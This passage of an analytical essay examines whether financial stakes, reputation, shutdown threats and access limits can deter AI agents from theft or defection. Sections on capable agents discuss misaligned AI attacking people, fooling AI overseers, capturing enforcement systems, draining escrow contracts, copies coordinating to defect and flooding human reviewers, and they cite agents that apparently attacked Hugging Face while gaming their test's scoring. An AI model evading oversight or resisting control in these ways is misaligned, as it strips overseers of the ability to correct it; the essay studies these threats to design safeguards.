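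A better reputation also increases the fees that a thief gives up. Gatta and colleagues show that when reputations change very slowly and the agent has no stake, a better reputation makes theft more tempting if θ, the share of volume the agent can steal, is greater than f/(1 − β). Here f is the fee rate, β is the present value of a dollar in the next period, and f/(1 − β) is the value of collecting the fee in every period forever, as a share of volume. With a 5 percent fee and a β of 0.95, that value is 100 percent of volume, so a better reputation strengthens the incentive to be honest for an agent that can steal half. With a β of 0.80, it is only 25 percent, so a better reputation makes theft more tempting for the same agent. Clients should therefore worry more about an agent whose operator is impatient or rarely gets work.

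After a theft, an agent that keeps its identity gets a bad mark but retains much of its record, while one that has to start again with a new identity loses all of it. Gatta and colleagues find that a forced restart generally deters theft better. But their model imposes one outcome or the other, and a real operator may be able to choose. It will abandon a damaged identity only if that identity no longer attracts clients, so being able to get a new one easily limits the harm from any loss of reputation.

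Stakes and reputation can also work against each other. In the model, agents that stay honest put less effort into their work when the required stake is larger, because each additional dollar of business brings in less profit. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. To make staking cheaper, they suggest paying interest on stakes or accepting assets with few other uses. Accepting such assets could backfire if the operator could not sell them for close to their official value, since the operator would then lose little by forfeiting them.

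In the running example, the stake costs so much that honest work no longer pays, a problem Gatta and colleagues warn about. The operator earns only 1 percent and could take everything, so with a 5 percent cost of capital and free new identities, the formula gives a stake of about $104,000. Locking it up for a year would cost $5,200, so a sensible operator would turn down the job because it would lose about $4,200 whether it worked honestly or stole the money.

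### Cheap identities

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled a large community whose members can change their names at will. People can still cooperate if established members treat newcomers badly until they have earned some trust, because a cheat who returns under a new name must go through this again. Honest newcomers suffer too, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement could do much better in their model. Entry fees would let members trust newcomers immediately, but would keep out people for whom membership is not worth the fee.

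ERC-8004 lets anyone register an agent and lets clients publish feedback about it. Xiong and colleagues examined its records on three blockchains from its launch in early 2026 until May 13:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
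| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting feedback | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose first funds came from the same source. A shared source does not prove that one person controls them, because a service such as an exchange may send many customers their first coins from a single address. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels on one agent after another, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

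An agent loses little when it forfeits a reputation that took almost no effort to build. One perfect score was typically enough to raise an agent's average above 90 out of 100. In the worked case of Gatta and colleagues' model, the threshold would rise from 36 to 46 percent of volume if starting again were free.

Honest agents can lose their reputations just as easily. The registry accepts scores far outside any normal rating scale, so one extremely negative score could reduce an agent's average to zero, even for the most frequently rated agent, which had 1,552 entries averaging 99.9. This weakens deterrence in the same way as mistaken forfeitures. The standard's documentation warns against averaging all feedback and leaves clients to choose which reviewers to trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that the systems for rating reviewers did not yet exist.

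An owner with many agents can also sacrifice the reputation of one and keep working through the rest. On Ethereum, the top 1 percent of wallets owned 58.5 percent of the registered agents, although some large holders are platforms that register agents for others.

Because ERC-8004 identities are transferable, a thief can also buy an agent with a good record instead of building one. Transferability does give an operator that plans to retire a reason to keep its record clean, because it can sell the identity afterwards. But the identity adds to the buyer's effective stake only what it is still worth to the buyer, and clients may not notice that the owner has changed.

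So far, little money depends on these reputations. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents in total and the mean was $16.74. Income on this scale adds almost nothing to an effective stake.

Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction with each review and giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more. This would stop the crudest manipulation, but an operator could still pay its own agent from a second wallet and get the money back. A commission on every payment would make this expensive. At 5 percent, faking a history of $100,000 in sales would cost $5,000, and a thief would have to pay it again for each new identity.

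## Can any stake restrain a very capable AI agent?

The agents in the examples so far handle a trading account or a customer list. Some AI safety researchers hope stakes can also help restrain far more capable systems. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first emerge from a network of narrower agents that trade with each other and divide up work. They propose keeping these agents in a controlled market with four layers of protection: the rules of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring and outside regulation.

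The market rules require an agent to stake a bond in escrow before it accepts a high-consequence task. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the harmed party or to an insurance pool.

The proposal gives no figure for the bond and no way to calculate one. This is a serious gap because a bond must be at least g/q to deter a deliberate breach, and the gain g is likely to be largest and hardest to estimate in high-consequence tasks. The bond is also poorly suited to the danger that most concerns Tomašev and colleagues, which comes from groups of agents. Suppose one agent collects addresses, another drafts a misleading offer and a third sends it out. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single agent may be fully responsible for such an outcome, so the overseer might struggle to decide whose bond to take.

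They do not expect the bond to be enough on its own, but there is an argument that no bond, however large, could serve the purpose they give it.

### The argument against relying on stakes

The argument has four premises:

1. An agent can lose at most what it has.
2. A capable enough agent will sometimes find an opportunity worth more than that, even after allowing for detection.
3. The agent does whatever brings it the most on average.
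4. Whoever enforces the forfeiture can still do so after the agent defects.

Some defections are therefore too profitable for any stake to deter. An agent that owns W cannot post a stake S larger than W, so it loses at most W even if forfeiture is certain. It will defect whenever it would gain more than W.

This argument is not specific to AI. A bank cashier also handles more money than she owns, but if she stole it she could go to prison and would lose her career, and she may also think stealing is wrong. Whether the argument applies to an AI agent depends on whether anything similar restrains it. The argument also assumes that enforcement survives, which favors stakes, because a stake is even less useful against an agent that can disable the escrow.

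### Losing access or being shut down

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the market could revoke the credentials of an agent that breaches trust, so the agent would have more than money to lose. They also want every agent's identity tied to the verified legal identity of its owner, which would make it harder for the owner to start again with a new agent.

This penalty grows with the agent's abilities. The operator who earns $1,000 a year from honest work had future fees worth $19,000. On the same assumptions, an agent that earns its operator $1 million a year has future fees worth $19 million, and the operator would lose them all if the market excluded it for good. A very capable agent may therefore have larger temptations but also much more to lose. The penalty still has a ceiling, though, and it falls on the operator, who may not control what the agent does. (A client may also be able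 to make a richer owner pay, which raises the ceiling further.)

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the threat of shutdown, which seems the obvious direct penalty for an agent, would do little to deter an advanced AI that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people do not want. Its owner would have strong reason to replace it with a better-aligned system even if it behaved well, so the AI would already expect to be shut down.

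Suppose that continuing to operate is worth v to an AI, in terms of its own goals. Its owner will certainly shut it down if it defects, but there is a 90 percent chance that it will be shut down this year even if it doesn't. The threat of shutdown then puts only a tenth of v at risk. Mistaken forfeitures weaken a stake in the same way, because the agent may lose the stake even if it keeps its commitment.

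A more selective off-switch would be a better deterrent. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that legal rights for AI need not prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system, given due process and a balancing of competing rights. It also argues that advanced systems may be less inclined to cooperate if people can delete them at will. In the example above, if good behavior reduced the chance of a shutdown to 10 percent, the threat would put nine tenths of v at risk.

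Temporary suspension is a milder option. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that people can take an AI system offline for a while without permanently harming it, and arguably without harming it at all. This makes suspension a good precaution while investigators find out what happened, but a weak penalty unless the agent loses something from the delay.

All of these penalties require someone to be able to reach the agent. Marino and Juels describe agents on decentralized networks that may be impossible to identify or disable. Generally, nobody can freeze a blockchain account either, though the issuers of some stablecoins (tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency) can freeze or confiscate those coins. But an agent that nobody can find or switch off has only its stake to lose, as the argument assumes.

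### Giving AI systems property of their own

Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems more to lose by letting them own property, make enforceable contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. Their proposal concerns future systems that are misaligned, can plan strategically and are powerful enough to threaten people, though not powerful enough to be sure of winning.

They begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma between humans and AI. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack.

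In their view, a right not to be deleted would not reliably solve this. People could still make the AI work entirely for them, and the AI would obey only if this left it with more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting back. People would need to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone. Both conditions can hold if the two sides have 5,000 to divide, but not if they have only 3,999.

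Trade creates new value. In the model, each side gains 3 from every exchange of work for computing power. An attack ends all future trade, and 1,667 exchanges bring each side 5,001, more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges required. This is true only if the AI is patient. If β is the present value of one unit received in the next round, then trading forever is worth

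3/(1 − β),

which exceeds 5,000 only when β is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade every day, cooperation can survive a discount of about 20 percent a year. If they trade once a month, it can survive only about 0.7 percent. The chance that people will cancel the AI's rights or shut it down counts as a discount too. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the same problem would arise with others.

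Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation is not the only equilibrium, even with a patient AI. Either side does better to attack if it expects the other to. When long-run trade is worth 5,001, the AI attacks if it thinks there is more than a 0.1 percent chance that people will. When trade is worth 10,000, it attacks only if that chance exceeds 83 percent. So the benefits of trade have to be much larger than the prize for attacking.

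Once an AI has property and contracts, a court can fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business, matching the penalty to the offense. Salib and Goldstein would base fines on how useful the violation was to an AI trying to become too powerful to control, rather than on the harm done. This is sensible for deterrence, which depends on the agent's gain, but a court would find that gain very hard to measure.

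An AI's property can serve as a stake only if someone can take it away. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computing resources it needs to exist, and that these rights should be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. Such rights might reassure the AI, but the assets they protect could not serve as a stake.

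AI systems that become richer could spend the money on becoming more powerful, so Salib and Goldstein would forbid them from investing in weapons or political influence, or from improving their own abilities without human oversight. They also argue that granting AI systems rights is unlikely to increase the danger overall, because without rights the AI would attack almost immediately. That prediction comes from their model, and anyone who doubts it has more reason to worry about what an AI would do with its wealth.

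Kovač's objection to a separate legal status for AI also applies here, because victims might be able to collect only what the AI had saved.

### How much agents can take

Whether an agent will find opportunities worth more than it owns depends on what it can access. An agent that can only spend $900 on a hotel cannot steal millions, however capable it is. Restricting an agent's access may be cheaper than raising its stake.

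Smart contracts are a difficult case because anybody can send them transactions and some hold a great deal of money. In November 2025, an attacker stole more than $120 million from Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies. The following month, the AI company Anthropic published a study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues of how much AI agents could take from faulty smart contracts. They ran all their tests in simulators, so no real money was at risk:

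| Smart contracts tested | Number exploited | Total taken in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 405 that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 | 207 | $550.1 million |
| Those that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended | 19 | $4.6 million |
| 2,849 recent ones with no known flaws | 2 | $3,694 |

The $550.1 million figure probably overstates what the agents could find on their own. They started with contracts that had already proved faulty, and their training data may have included descriptions of some of the thefts. The $4.6 million figure largely avoids the training data problem, but the contracts behind it were also known to be faulty.

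The $3,694 is the best guide to what an agent could have found on its own in 2025. Running GPT-5, an OpenAI model, on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218, and no operator would knowingly risk a $20,000 stake for that amount.

However, the occasional very large gain matters more than the average. Two contracts accounted for 92 percent of the $4.6 million, and one of them yielded $3.5 million. The other 17 yielded an average of about $22,000. If 60 percent of thefts led to forfeiture, a stake of about $37,000 would deter a theft of $22,000, but deterring one of $3.5 million would take about $5.8 million. A stake that an operator chose with typical opportunities in mind would not deter the most damaging thefts. These figures also assume that stealing from a stranger breaches the agent's promise to its client. If the escrow contract does not cover such thefts, the stake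 does not deter them.

The total that the best models could take from contracts exploited in 2025 also doubled about every 1.3 months over the year before the study. If an agent's temptations grew at that rate, a stake three times as large as necessary would be too small after about two months. Xiao and colleagues expect the growth to level off eventually, and the total over a fixed set of faulty contracts is not the same as the temptation facing a particular agent. But models released since the study may be able to take more, so the 2025 figures are a poor basis for setting a stake now.

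The study clearly shows that some opportunities are worth far more than an ordinary stake and that agents could exploit them when somebody pointed them at the right contract. It gives much less evidence that an agent would come across them in the course of its work.

### Agents that avoid risk or want something else

Suppose an agent has staked everything it owns, worth W. If it defects, it is certain to lose the stake but has a 1 percent chance of gaining 10,000W. The average gain is 100W, so a risk-neutral agent defects, even though it will be left with nothing 99 times out of 100.

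Other agents would refuse. Economists use a utility function to describe how much somebody values each level of wealth. If the function is concave, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, and if it is bounded, there is a limit that no amount of money can exceed. In the following table, having W is worth 1 to the agent and having nothing is worth 0, so the agent defects if the gamble is worth more than 1 to it:

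| How the agent values money | Value of the gamble | Chance of success above which it defects |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 100 | 0.01% |
| By its square root | 1 | 1% |
| By its cube root | 0.22 | 4.6% |
| In proportion, but only up to 50W | 0.5 | 2% |

The argument against stakes therefore fails for agents that are cautious enough or easily satisfied, at least when defection is unlikely to succeed. But greater capability is likely to improve the odds, and with a 5 percent chance of success every agent in the table defects. If success is certain, caution makes no difference. Any agent that prefers more money to less will give up $20,000 to get $30,000 for sure, so only an agent content with what it already has would decline.

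Risk aversion also only modestly reduces the stake needed to deter ordinary temptations. If taking a $30,000 gain carries a 60 percent chance of forfeiting the stake, deterring a risk-neutral operator requires a $50,000 stake. If the operator owns $100,000 in all and has logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, about $46,000 is enough.

Copying can make a cautious AI more willing to gamble. Salib and Goldstein note that copies of an AI that share the same goals and can coordinate effectively act as one decision-maker. Suppose 100 copies each own W, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of gaining 10,000W by defecting. If they all defect, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. An AI that values wealth by its cube root would refuse this gamble if it were alone, but if it cares about the total wealth of all the copies, it does better when they all defect.

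In Salib and Goldstein's model, caution can make an AI more likely to attack, because an AI that cooperates gets nothing if people attack first. When trade is worth 10,000, a risk-neutral AI cooperates as long as it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 83 percent. For a cautious AI that values its payoffs by their square roots, that threshold falls to 48 percent.

A developer might try to train an agent to be cautious about money by making its reward level off as the amount of money grows. Standard reinforcement learning favors whatever earns the highest average reward, but the developer chooses how that reward depends on money. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) notes that economists treat allocating property rights as a way of determining somebody's rewards, so giving an AI "property rights" could simply mean building the proceeds of an activity into its reward function.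 Marino and Juels warn, however, that an agent may not fully absorb the objective its developer chose, or may pick up others during training.

If an agent's reward does not depend on money, the threat of forfeiting a stake may not deter it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the main goal of the agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face seemed to be understanding how their test was scored. A stake has no direct influence on an agent with such a goal, though it may give the operator a reason to supervise the agent more closely.

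Money might matter to such an agent indirectly because, as Marino and Juels point out, resources make nearly every goal easier to achieve. An agent that needs computing power for a long project has a reason to keep $20,000 that it could spend on the project. But if the $20,000 belongs to the operator and would never have paid for the project, losing it leaves the agent no worse off.

### Agents that could defeat the enforcer

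Salib and Goldstein explain why a contract cannot secure a promise not to overthrow those who enforce it. If an AI broke that promise and succeeded, no court would remain to hear the case, and perhaps nobody to bring it, so the AI would lose its stake only if it failed.

Suppose the attempt has a chance s of succeeding and bringing the AI a gain of G, and that the AI always loses its stake if it fails. A stake deters a risk-neutral AI only if

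(1 − s)S ≥ sG, or equivalently S ≥ sG/(1 − s).

If an AI has a 1 percent chance of success, the stake must be about 1 percent of the gain to restrain it. At 50 percent, the stake must equal the gain, and at 99 percent, it must be 99 times the gain. A more capable AI therefore requires a larger stake, and no stake is large enough if success is certain.

An agent that can reliably fool the judge deciding whether it forfeits its bond can keep the bond, whatever the size, without overthrowing a government. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, that judge is an AI overseer. They warn that agents might manipulate AI judges, which would therefore need strong safeguards and independent providers.

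The escrow itself may also have flaws. If it is a smart contract, an agent able to exploit it could take back its own stake and perhaps everyone else's. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount an agent could steal depended mainly on how much money the contract held, so requiring larger stakes makes the escrow a more attractive target. Xiao and colleagues also encourage using the same models to search a contract for flaws before anybody deposits money.

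Some deterrents would still work without the courts. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between humans and AI that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side is equally likely to win. Each side could expect 40 percent of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more. If the AI had a 90 percent chance of winning, it could expect 72 percent, and people would have to accept much worse terms to avoid a war.

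People could protect themselves by making an attack more damaging to the attacker or less likely to succeed. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch, which could be useful even if it worked only some of the time, or a system that would cripple production of advanced computer chips in an emergency. They expect losing chip production to hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people.

Other AI systems might also help restrain a very capable agent. *Against Coercion* considers the objection that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, might stay in a social contract with humans only while it was useful. One of its replies is that AI systems would value the contract as protection against each other. If several systems were about equally powerful, one that defected would still have to face the rest. This protection would be much weaker if the systems were copies of one another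 or could agree to divide the gains.

Salib and Goldstein accept that none of these incentives would restrain an AI that could defeat people while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trading with them. They think such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might save time by paying them to do less important work if its own time and computing power were limited.

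Less powerful AI agents could still do great damage by taking over the institutions meant to control them. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people or agents could capture the systems that enforce the market's rules. Whoever controlled those systems might disable the safeguards or use them against others, for instance by confiscating the stakes of honest rivals.

Capture also makes several layers of protection less useful, because they work best when they fail largely independently. If each of four layers independently stops 90 percent of dangerous attempts, only one in 10,000 gets through. But if an agent can disable three of them by capturing one central system, one attempt in ten gets through the remaining layer. Tomašev and colleagues recommend several independent overseers with the power to intervene, which would help as long as the agent could not manipulate them all.

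## Keeping the possible gain below the stake

A client who cannot get a larger stake can instead limit how much the agent can gain by stealing. In the running example, a $20,000 stake and a 60 percent chance of forfeiture deter any theft worth less than $12,000, so the stake would be large enough if the agent could never take $12,000 or more.

### Exchanging in small steps

Suppose two traders want to swap $10,000 for tokens on another blockchain. Whoever sends first could lose the full amount, so they split the swap into 100 steps. The buyer sends $100, the seller sends tokens worth $200, and they keep alternating transfers of $200 until the buyer makes a final payment of $100. Neither trader can gain more than $100 by quitting partway through.

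*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Ledger Swaps with Packetized Payments* (Dubovitskaya, Ackerer and Xu, 2021) shows that splitting a swap into small steps is not enough to make traders who care only about money finish it. Before the final payment, the buyer already has all the tokens, so such a buyer keeps the last $100. The seller can foresee this and stops one transfer earlier, which gives the buyer a reason to stop before that, and so on back to the start. In their model, a swap succeeds only if both traders are honest, meaning that they always finish. If 90 percent of traders are honest and they meet at random, 19 percent of swaps fail.

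For a swap with three transfers, Dubovitskaya and colleagues prove that even a trader who cares only about money will finish if quitting means losing a deposit worth slightly more than one step, plus an allowance for price changes. With 100 steps of $100 each and a steady price, a deposit of a little over $100 would be enough.

The allowance for price changes can be much larger than the step. Suppose the tokens rise by 5 percent when the buyer has paid $5,100 and the seller has delivered half the tokens. The seller still owes tokens now worth $5,250 and will receive only $4,900 more, so quitting saves $350. Dubovitskaya and colleagues suggest adjusting deposits as the price moves, but a seller who already wants to quit will not add to the deposit. The first deposit therefore needs a margin for likely price changes, unless the traders agree on a new price at each step.

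More steps also mean more transfer fees, and some goods, such as unique digital collectibles, cannot be divided.

### When the pieces are not equally valuable

*FileBounty* (Janin, Qin and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to sell a digital file in pieces to a buyer who knows the file's hash. The hash function processes the file block by block, so the buyer can check each piece against an intermediate result. The buyer signs a receipt for each piece, and if the sale breaks down, a smart contract pays the seller in proportion to the pieces delivered.

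In the proof that honesty is an equilibrium, each side deposits the full price, however many pieces the file is split into. For a $10,000 file, the seller locks up $10,000 and the buyer locks up $20,000, which covers the deposit and the price.

The value of a delivery may lie in a single piece, since a compressed file can be useless until the last piece arrives. Suppose a buyer pays $100 for each of 100 pieces, and handing over the complete file costs the seller $8,000 because it can no longer sell the file exclusively to somebody else. A seller who stops after 99 pieces collects $9,900 and keeps the $8,000, while an honest seller gets $10,000. The deposit must therefore exceed $7,900 to make stopping early unprofitable.

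Splitting the file makes this problem worse. If the seller sent the file in one piece and got nothing unless it was delivered, the $10,000 price would be reason enough to deliver. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's protocol can use tiny deposits partly because the seller gets nothing for a file that fails the check.

The buyer, conversely, is tempted to stop after the first piece if it contains everything the buyer wants, paying $100 and recovering the other $9,900. Much smaller deposits would probably be enough for a film or an image, where the value is spread more evenly. Janin and colleagues plan for the worst case because nobody can be sure how each side values each piece.

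Using several sellers raises the total deposit again. If ten sellers each supply a tenth of the file for $1,000, any one of them might hold the part that matters. Each seller therefore needs to deposit $10,000, which brings the total to $100,000.

Much of the work that people give to agents is like the compressed file, in that it may be useless until it is complete. A client who pays for a software project in ten stages may have nothing usable after nine, and the agent's operator could then demand more money for the tenth.

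### Counting only what an attacker can take

Another approach is to work out how much of the value at risk an attacker could actually take. *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) does this for Ethereum, which in June 2023 carried about $410 billion in assets but had only $33 billion staked. An attacker on the ledger would forfeit about a third of the stake, or $11 billion, which looks far too little compared with the assets at risk.

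But the attackers could not award themselves the $410 billion, because honest participants check every transaction and would reject a false one. Attackers can instead publish a second version of the ledger that reverses recent transactions. If two people swapped tokens on the ledger, the reversal undoes both sides of the swap and nobody profits. The attackers gain only when somebody has already done something outside the ledger in response to a transaction, as when an exchange pays dollars for ether and the reversal returns the ether to the seller.

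The attackers also have to act quickly. If the second version appears late enough, everybody knows which one came first and ignores it. Deb and colleagues call the time before this the reversion period, and their condition for security is

one third of the total stake > value of the exposed transactions in any one reversion period.

If exchanges paid out $3 billion in that time, an attack would gain at most $3 billion and cost $11 billion. An exchange can remove its own payments from the total by waiting until the period ends to pay. A service that moves assets between blockchains has to wait longer, because attackers might also delay the evidence from reaching the second blockchain.

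Firms that don't want to wait can buy insurance. Validators set aside part of their stake to back it, and an auction sells the coverage two periods ahead so that an attack cannot reverse the purchase. After an attack, the protocol pays policyholders from the confiscated stake. If validators set aside 80 percent, the $11 billion would provide up to $8.8 billion of coverage, and the protocol would destroy the other $2.2 billion. If it destroyed nothing, attackers could buy all the insurance themselves and get their stake back. Destroying the $2.2 billion also protects small users who buy no insurance, as long as attackers could take less than that amount from them.

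The amount of insurance an exchange buys is also meant to indicate how much it pays out early, which nobody can see from the ledger. An exchange that buys too little, or none, hides some of what attackers could gain.

The bound also leaves out profits from betting on the token's price. Deb and colleagues include these profits when they define the gain from an attack, but their security condition counts only reversed transactions. An attacker who has sold the token short, as Ford and Böhme describe, could gain far more than $3 billion. The insured firms would still receive their payouts, but the stake might not have deterred the attack.

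### Holding payments until somebody can object

Waiting can protect the client in the running example too. Suppose the $100,000 sits in a wallet that delays every withdrawal by 48 hours, and the client can cancel one during that time. The agent keeps stolen money only if the client misses the withdrawal. This is the recoverable gain from earlier, for which the condition is qS ≥ (1 − q)g. In the table, q is the chance that the client cancels the theft and the operator loses its stake, and locking up money costs 5 percent a year:

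| Arrangement | Chance of forfeiture (q) | Stake that deters a $100,000 theft | Yearly cost of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 60% | $166,667 | $8,333 |
| 48-hour delay | 60% | $66,667 | $3,333 |
| 48-hour delay | 83.3% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| 48-hour delay | 95% | $5,263 | $263 |

So the existing $20,000 stake is enough if the client catches at least five out of every six thefts. An automatic alert for every withdrawal might achieve that, but a client who goes away for a week would miss any theft that week.

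The delay doesn't prevent theft disguised as a trade. The operator could create a worthless token and have the agent buy $100,000 of it, and the money would be gone by the time the client noticed. To prevent this, the wallet would also have to restrict the agent to widely traded tokens. A delay of this kind can't stop the agent from stealing a customer list either, because the agent can copy the list without moving any money.

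A contract can also hold the operator's stake and payment for a while after the work ends. Under the scheme in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a task is treated as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period by posting a bond as large as the agent's. An error found after that period affects only the agent's reputation.

### Limits on what an agent may do

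A more direct method is to limit the agent's authority. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, agents that have not yet earned trust face caps on the value of each transaction. For sensitive work, an agent gets access only when it needs it and loses it when the task ends. An agent that delegates part of the task to another agent can pass on only the access that part requires.

Baxi (2026) proposes basing the limits on tests in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*. Three sets of tests measure whether an agent follows its instructions when they are shortened, whether it rejects invented facts, and how it responds to pressure over ethical dilemmas. The weakest result decides the agent's tier, and each tier has a budget ceiling. Scores decline over time until the agent passes again, and any change to the underlying model cancels the certificate.

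Baxi proves that an agent's exposure, which he defines as the sum of the penalties in its current contracts, never exceeds its ceiling. An agent with five contracts that each carry a $2,000 penalty has an exposure of $10,000, even if each contract gives it control of $100,000. The theorem therefore limits what the agent owes for breaking its promises, but not what it could gain or how much damage it could do.

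The proof also assumes that the ceilings hold. Baxi leaves their enforcement to future work and suggests forfeitable computing credits, loss of reputation or escrow. Escrow would make the argument circular, since the ceiling is supposed to keep the gain below the stake, and the stake would have to keep the agent below the ceiling. No one has evaluated the system with real or simulated agents either. The tests could still help prevent accidents, since an agent that follows instructions under pressure is less likely to lose money by mistake. They offer less protection against a dishonest operator, because a reliable agent would follow that operator's instructions too.

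### Partly closed markets

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes limits around a whole market of agents. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and people would check code, payments and messages before they took effect outside the market. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity looked abnormal, and agents that gained computing power or new abilities too quickly would face quotas or quarantine.

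The market is useful only because it affects the outside world, but every channel that lets useful work out could also let harm out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They also doubt that people can check everything. A reviewer who spends a minute on each payment gets through 480 in an eight-hour day, and a busy group of agents could send that many in a few seconds. A capable agent might flood the reviewers on purpose, or mislead them.

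*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving agents their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. This could cap the gain from theft. If an operator steals $1 million in agent currency but can convert only $10,000 a month, it gets $10,000 in the first month, and somebody has time to investigate before it can convert more. But the operator could still spend the stolen currency inside the market, for instance on computing power, and an honest agent that needed to pay out $1 million in ordinary money would face the same limit.

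### Many small deals

When one stake backs many deals, a cap on each deal does not cap the total, so Bonded Recourse makes the bond cover all open exposure. Dubovitskaya and colleagues note that stepwise swaps have the same weakness, because a dishonest trader can start many at once.

In *XChange* (2020), a design for trading assets on a blockchain, traders consult a shared record and refuse to deal with anybody who currently owes the next payment in another trade. A cheat can then take only one payment, and splitting payments into parts keeps that amount small. The rule works only if everybody follows it and the record includes every debt. A cheat who can return under a new name can also cheat again.

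Cooperating agents are harder to limit. If each has its own stake, their combined stakes grow with the number of agents, which is enough as long as their possible gains only add up. But if one agent may propose a payment of any size and another may approve it, together they can empty the account, even though neither could steal anything alone. Baxi limits a chain of agents to the tier of its weakest member, but leaves open what happens when agents form coalitions in other ways. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that somebody can break a harmful project into tasks that each look harmless, so that possibly none of the agents notices what it is helping to do.

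Growth is a problem even without cooperation. Baxi claims to prove that his economy never becomes less safe as it grows. He measures safety as the agents' average robustness, weighted by exposure, but adding an agent less robust than the average lowers that average. Even if the average stayed the same, a thousand agents with $10,000 ceilings could together expose $10 million.

### Gains that no contract lists

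Spending caps and payment delays are designed for an agent that gains by taking money. An agent that can read email, browse the web and run programs could gain in many other ways, too many to list in a contract. The client therefore has to limit what the agent can access, whether or not anyone has thought of a way to misuse it.

Suppose a customer-service agent can open one customer's record for each request it handles. At 50 requests a day, it would need 2,000 days to copy a list of 100,000 customers. The same agent with access to the whole database could copy the list in minutes, and a $500 spending cap would not prevent this.

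Tighter limits make the agent less useful, though. Suppose the agent in the running example earns 8 percent a year on the money it manages. With the full $100,000, it earns $8,000. If the client lets it manage only $12,000, the most the stake protects without a delay, it earns $960, which is less than the operator's $1,000 fee.

An intermediate limit does not help. When q is 60 percent and the operator can keep what it steals, each dollar under management needs $1.67 of stake, which costs 8.3 cents a year to lock up, while the dollar earns only 8 cents. The delayed withdrawal works better here because it restricts only the removal of money and leaves the agent free to trade with the whole account. With a 95 percent chance of catching a theft, the stake costs about a quarter of a cent a year per dollar under management.

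A good limit therefore blocks what the agent could profitably misuse and allows what it needs for the job. This is easy for the trading account but much harder for a general assistant, which may need to message strangers to do its job but could also use that ability dishonestly.

### Who keeps the agent inside the limit

A stake deters an agent from defecting only while the most the agent could gain from all its deals together is less than the expected loss of its stake. Something other than the stake must enforce this limit, because exceeding it is itself a defection, and the agent might gain more by doing so than it has posted.

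The transfer limit has to be outside the operator's control, for example in a wallet whose rules only the client can alter. If a $10,000 limit is a setting in the operator's own software, an operator that wants to steal $100,000 will change the setting. The client should also check that the limit works, because an operator that finds a way around it has an incentive to keep quiet until the account is full.

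A client can keep the possible gain below the stake for one account, but not for a whole market. *Virtual Agent Economies* points out that no single participant controls how closed a market is, because that depends on everybody's choices. A business that connects its agents directly to the outside world gets all the extra revenue, while everyone in the market shares the added risk. The researchers expect that, without an agreement or a regulator to prevent this, agents will end up in a market that is open almost by accident.

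## Owners, sureties and insurers behind the agent

When an agent could take or destroy more than its operator can stake, the client can look for somebody richer to guarantee the promise. A parent company, the developer of the AI model, a lender, a surety or an insurer might agree, or be required by law, to pay what the operator cannot.

A guarantor helps the client recover its losses but doesn't necessarily make the agent safer. Suppose a guarantor promises to cover the $80,000 that the $20,000 stake leaves unpaid in the running example. The client now has full cover, but the operator still loses only $20,000 after an accident and takes no more care than before. A guarantor improves the operator's conduct only if it supervises the agent, charges more when the operator takes risks, or recovers its payment from the operator. Sureties usually have a right to recover what they pay, but that right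 is worth little if the operator has nothing left.

### Owners and developers

A parent company can supervise the operator directly. If a court can make the parent pay the client's whole loss, the parent has good reason to insist on full precautions. With the earlier accident figures, the operator would spend $3,000 on care instead of about $1,390, and the risk of losing the client's money would fall from 5 percent to 1 percent.

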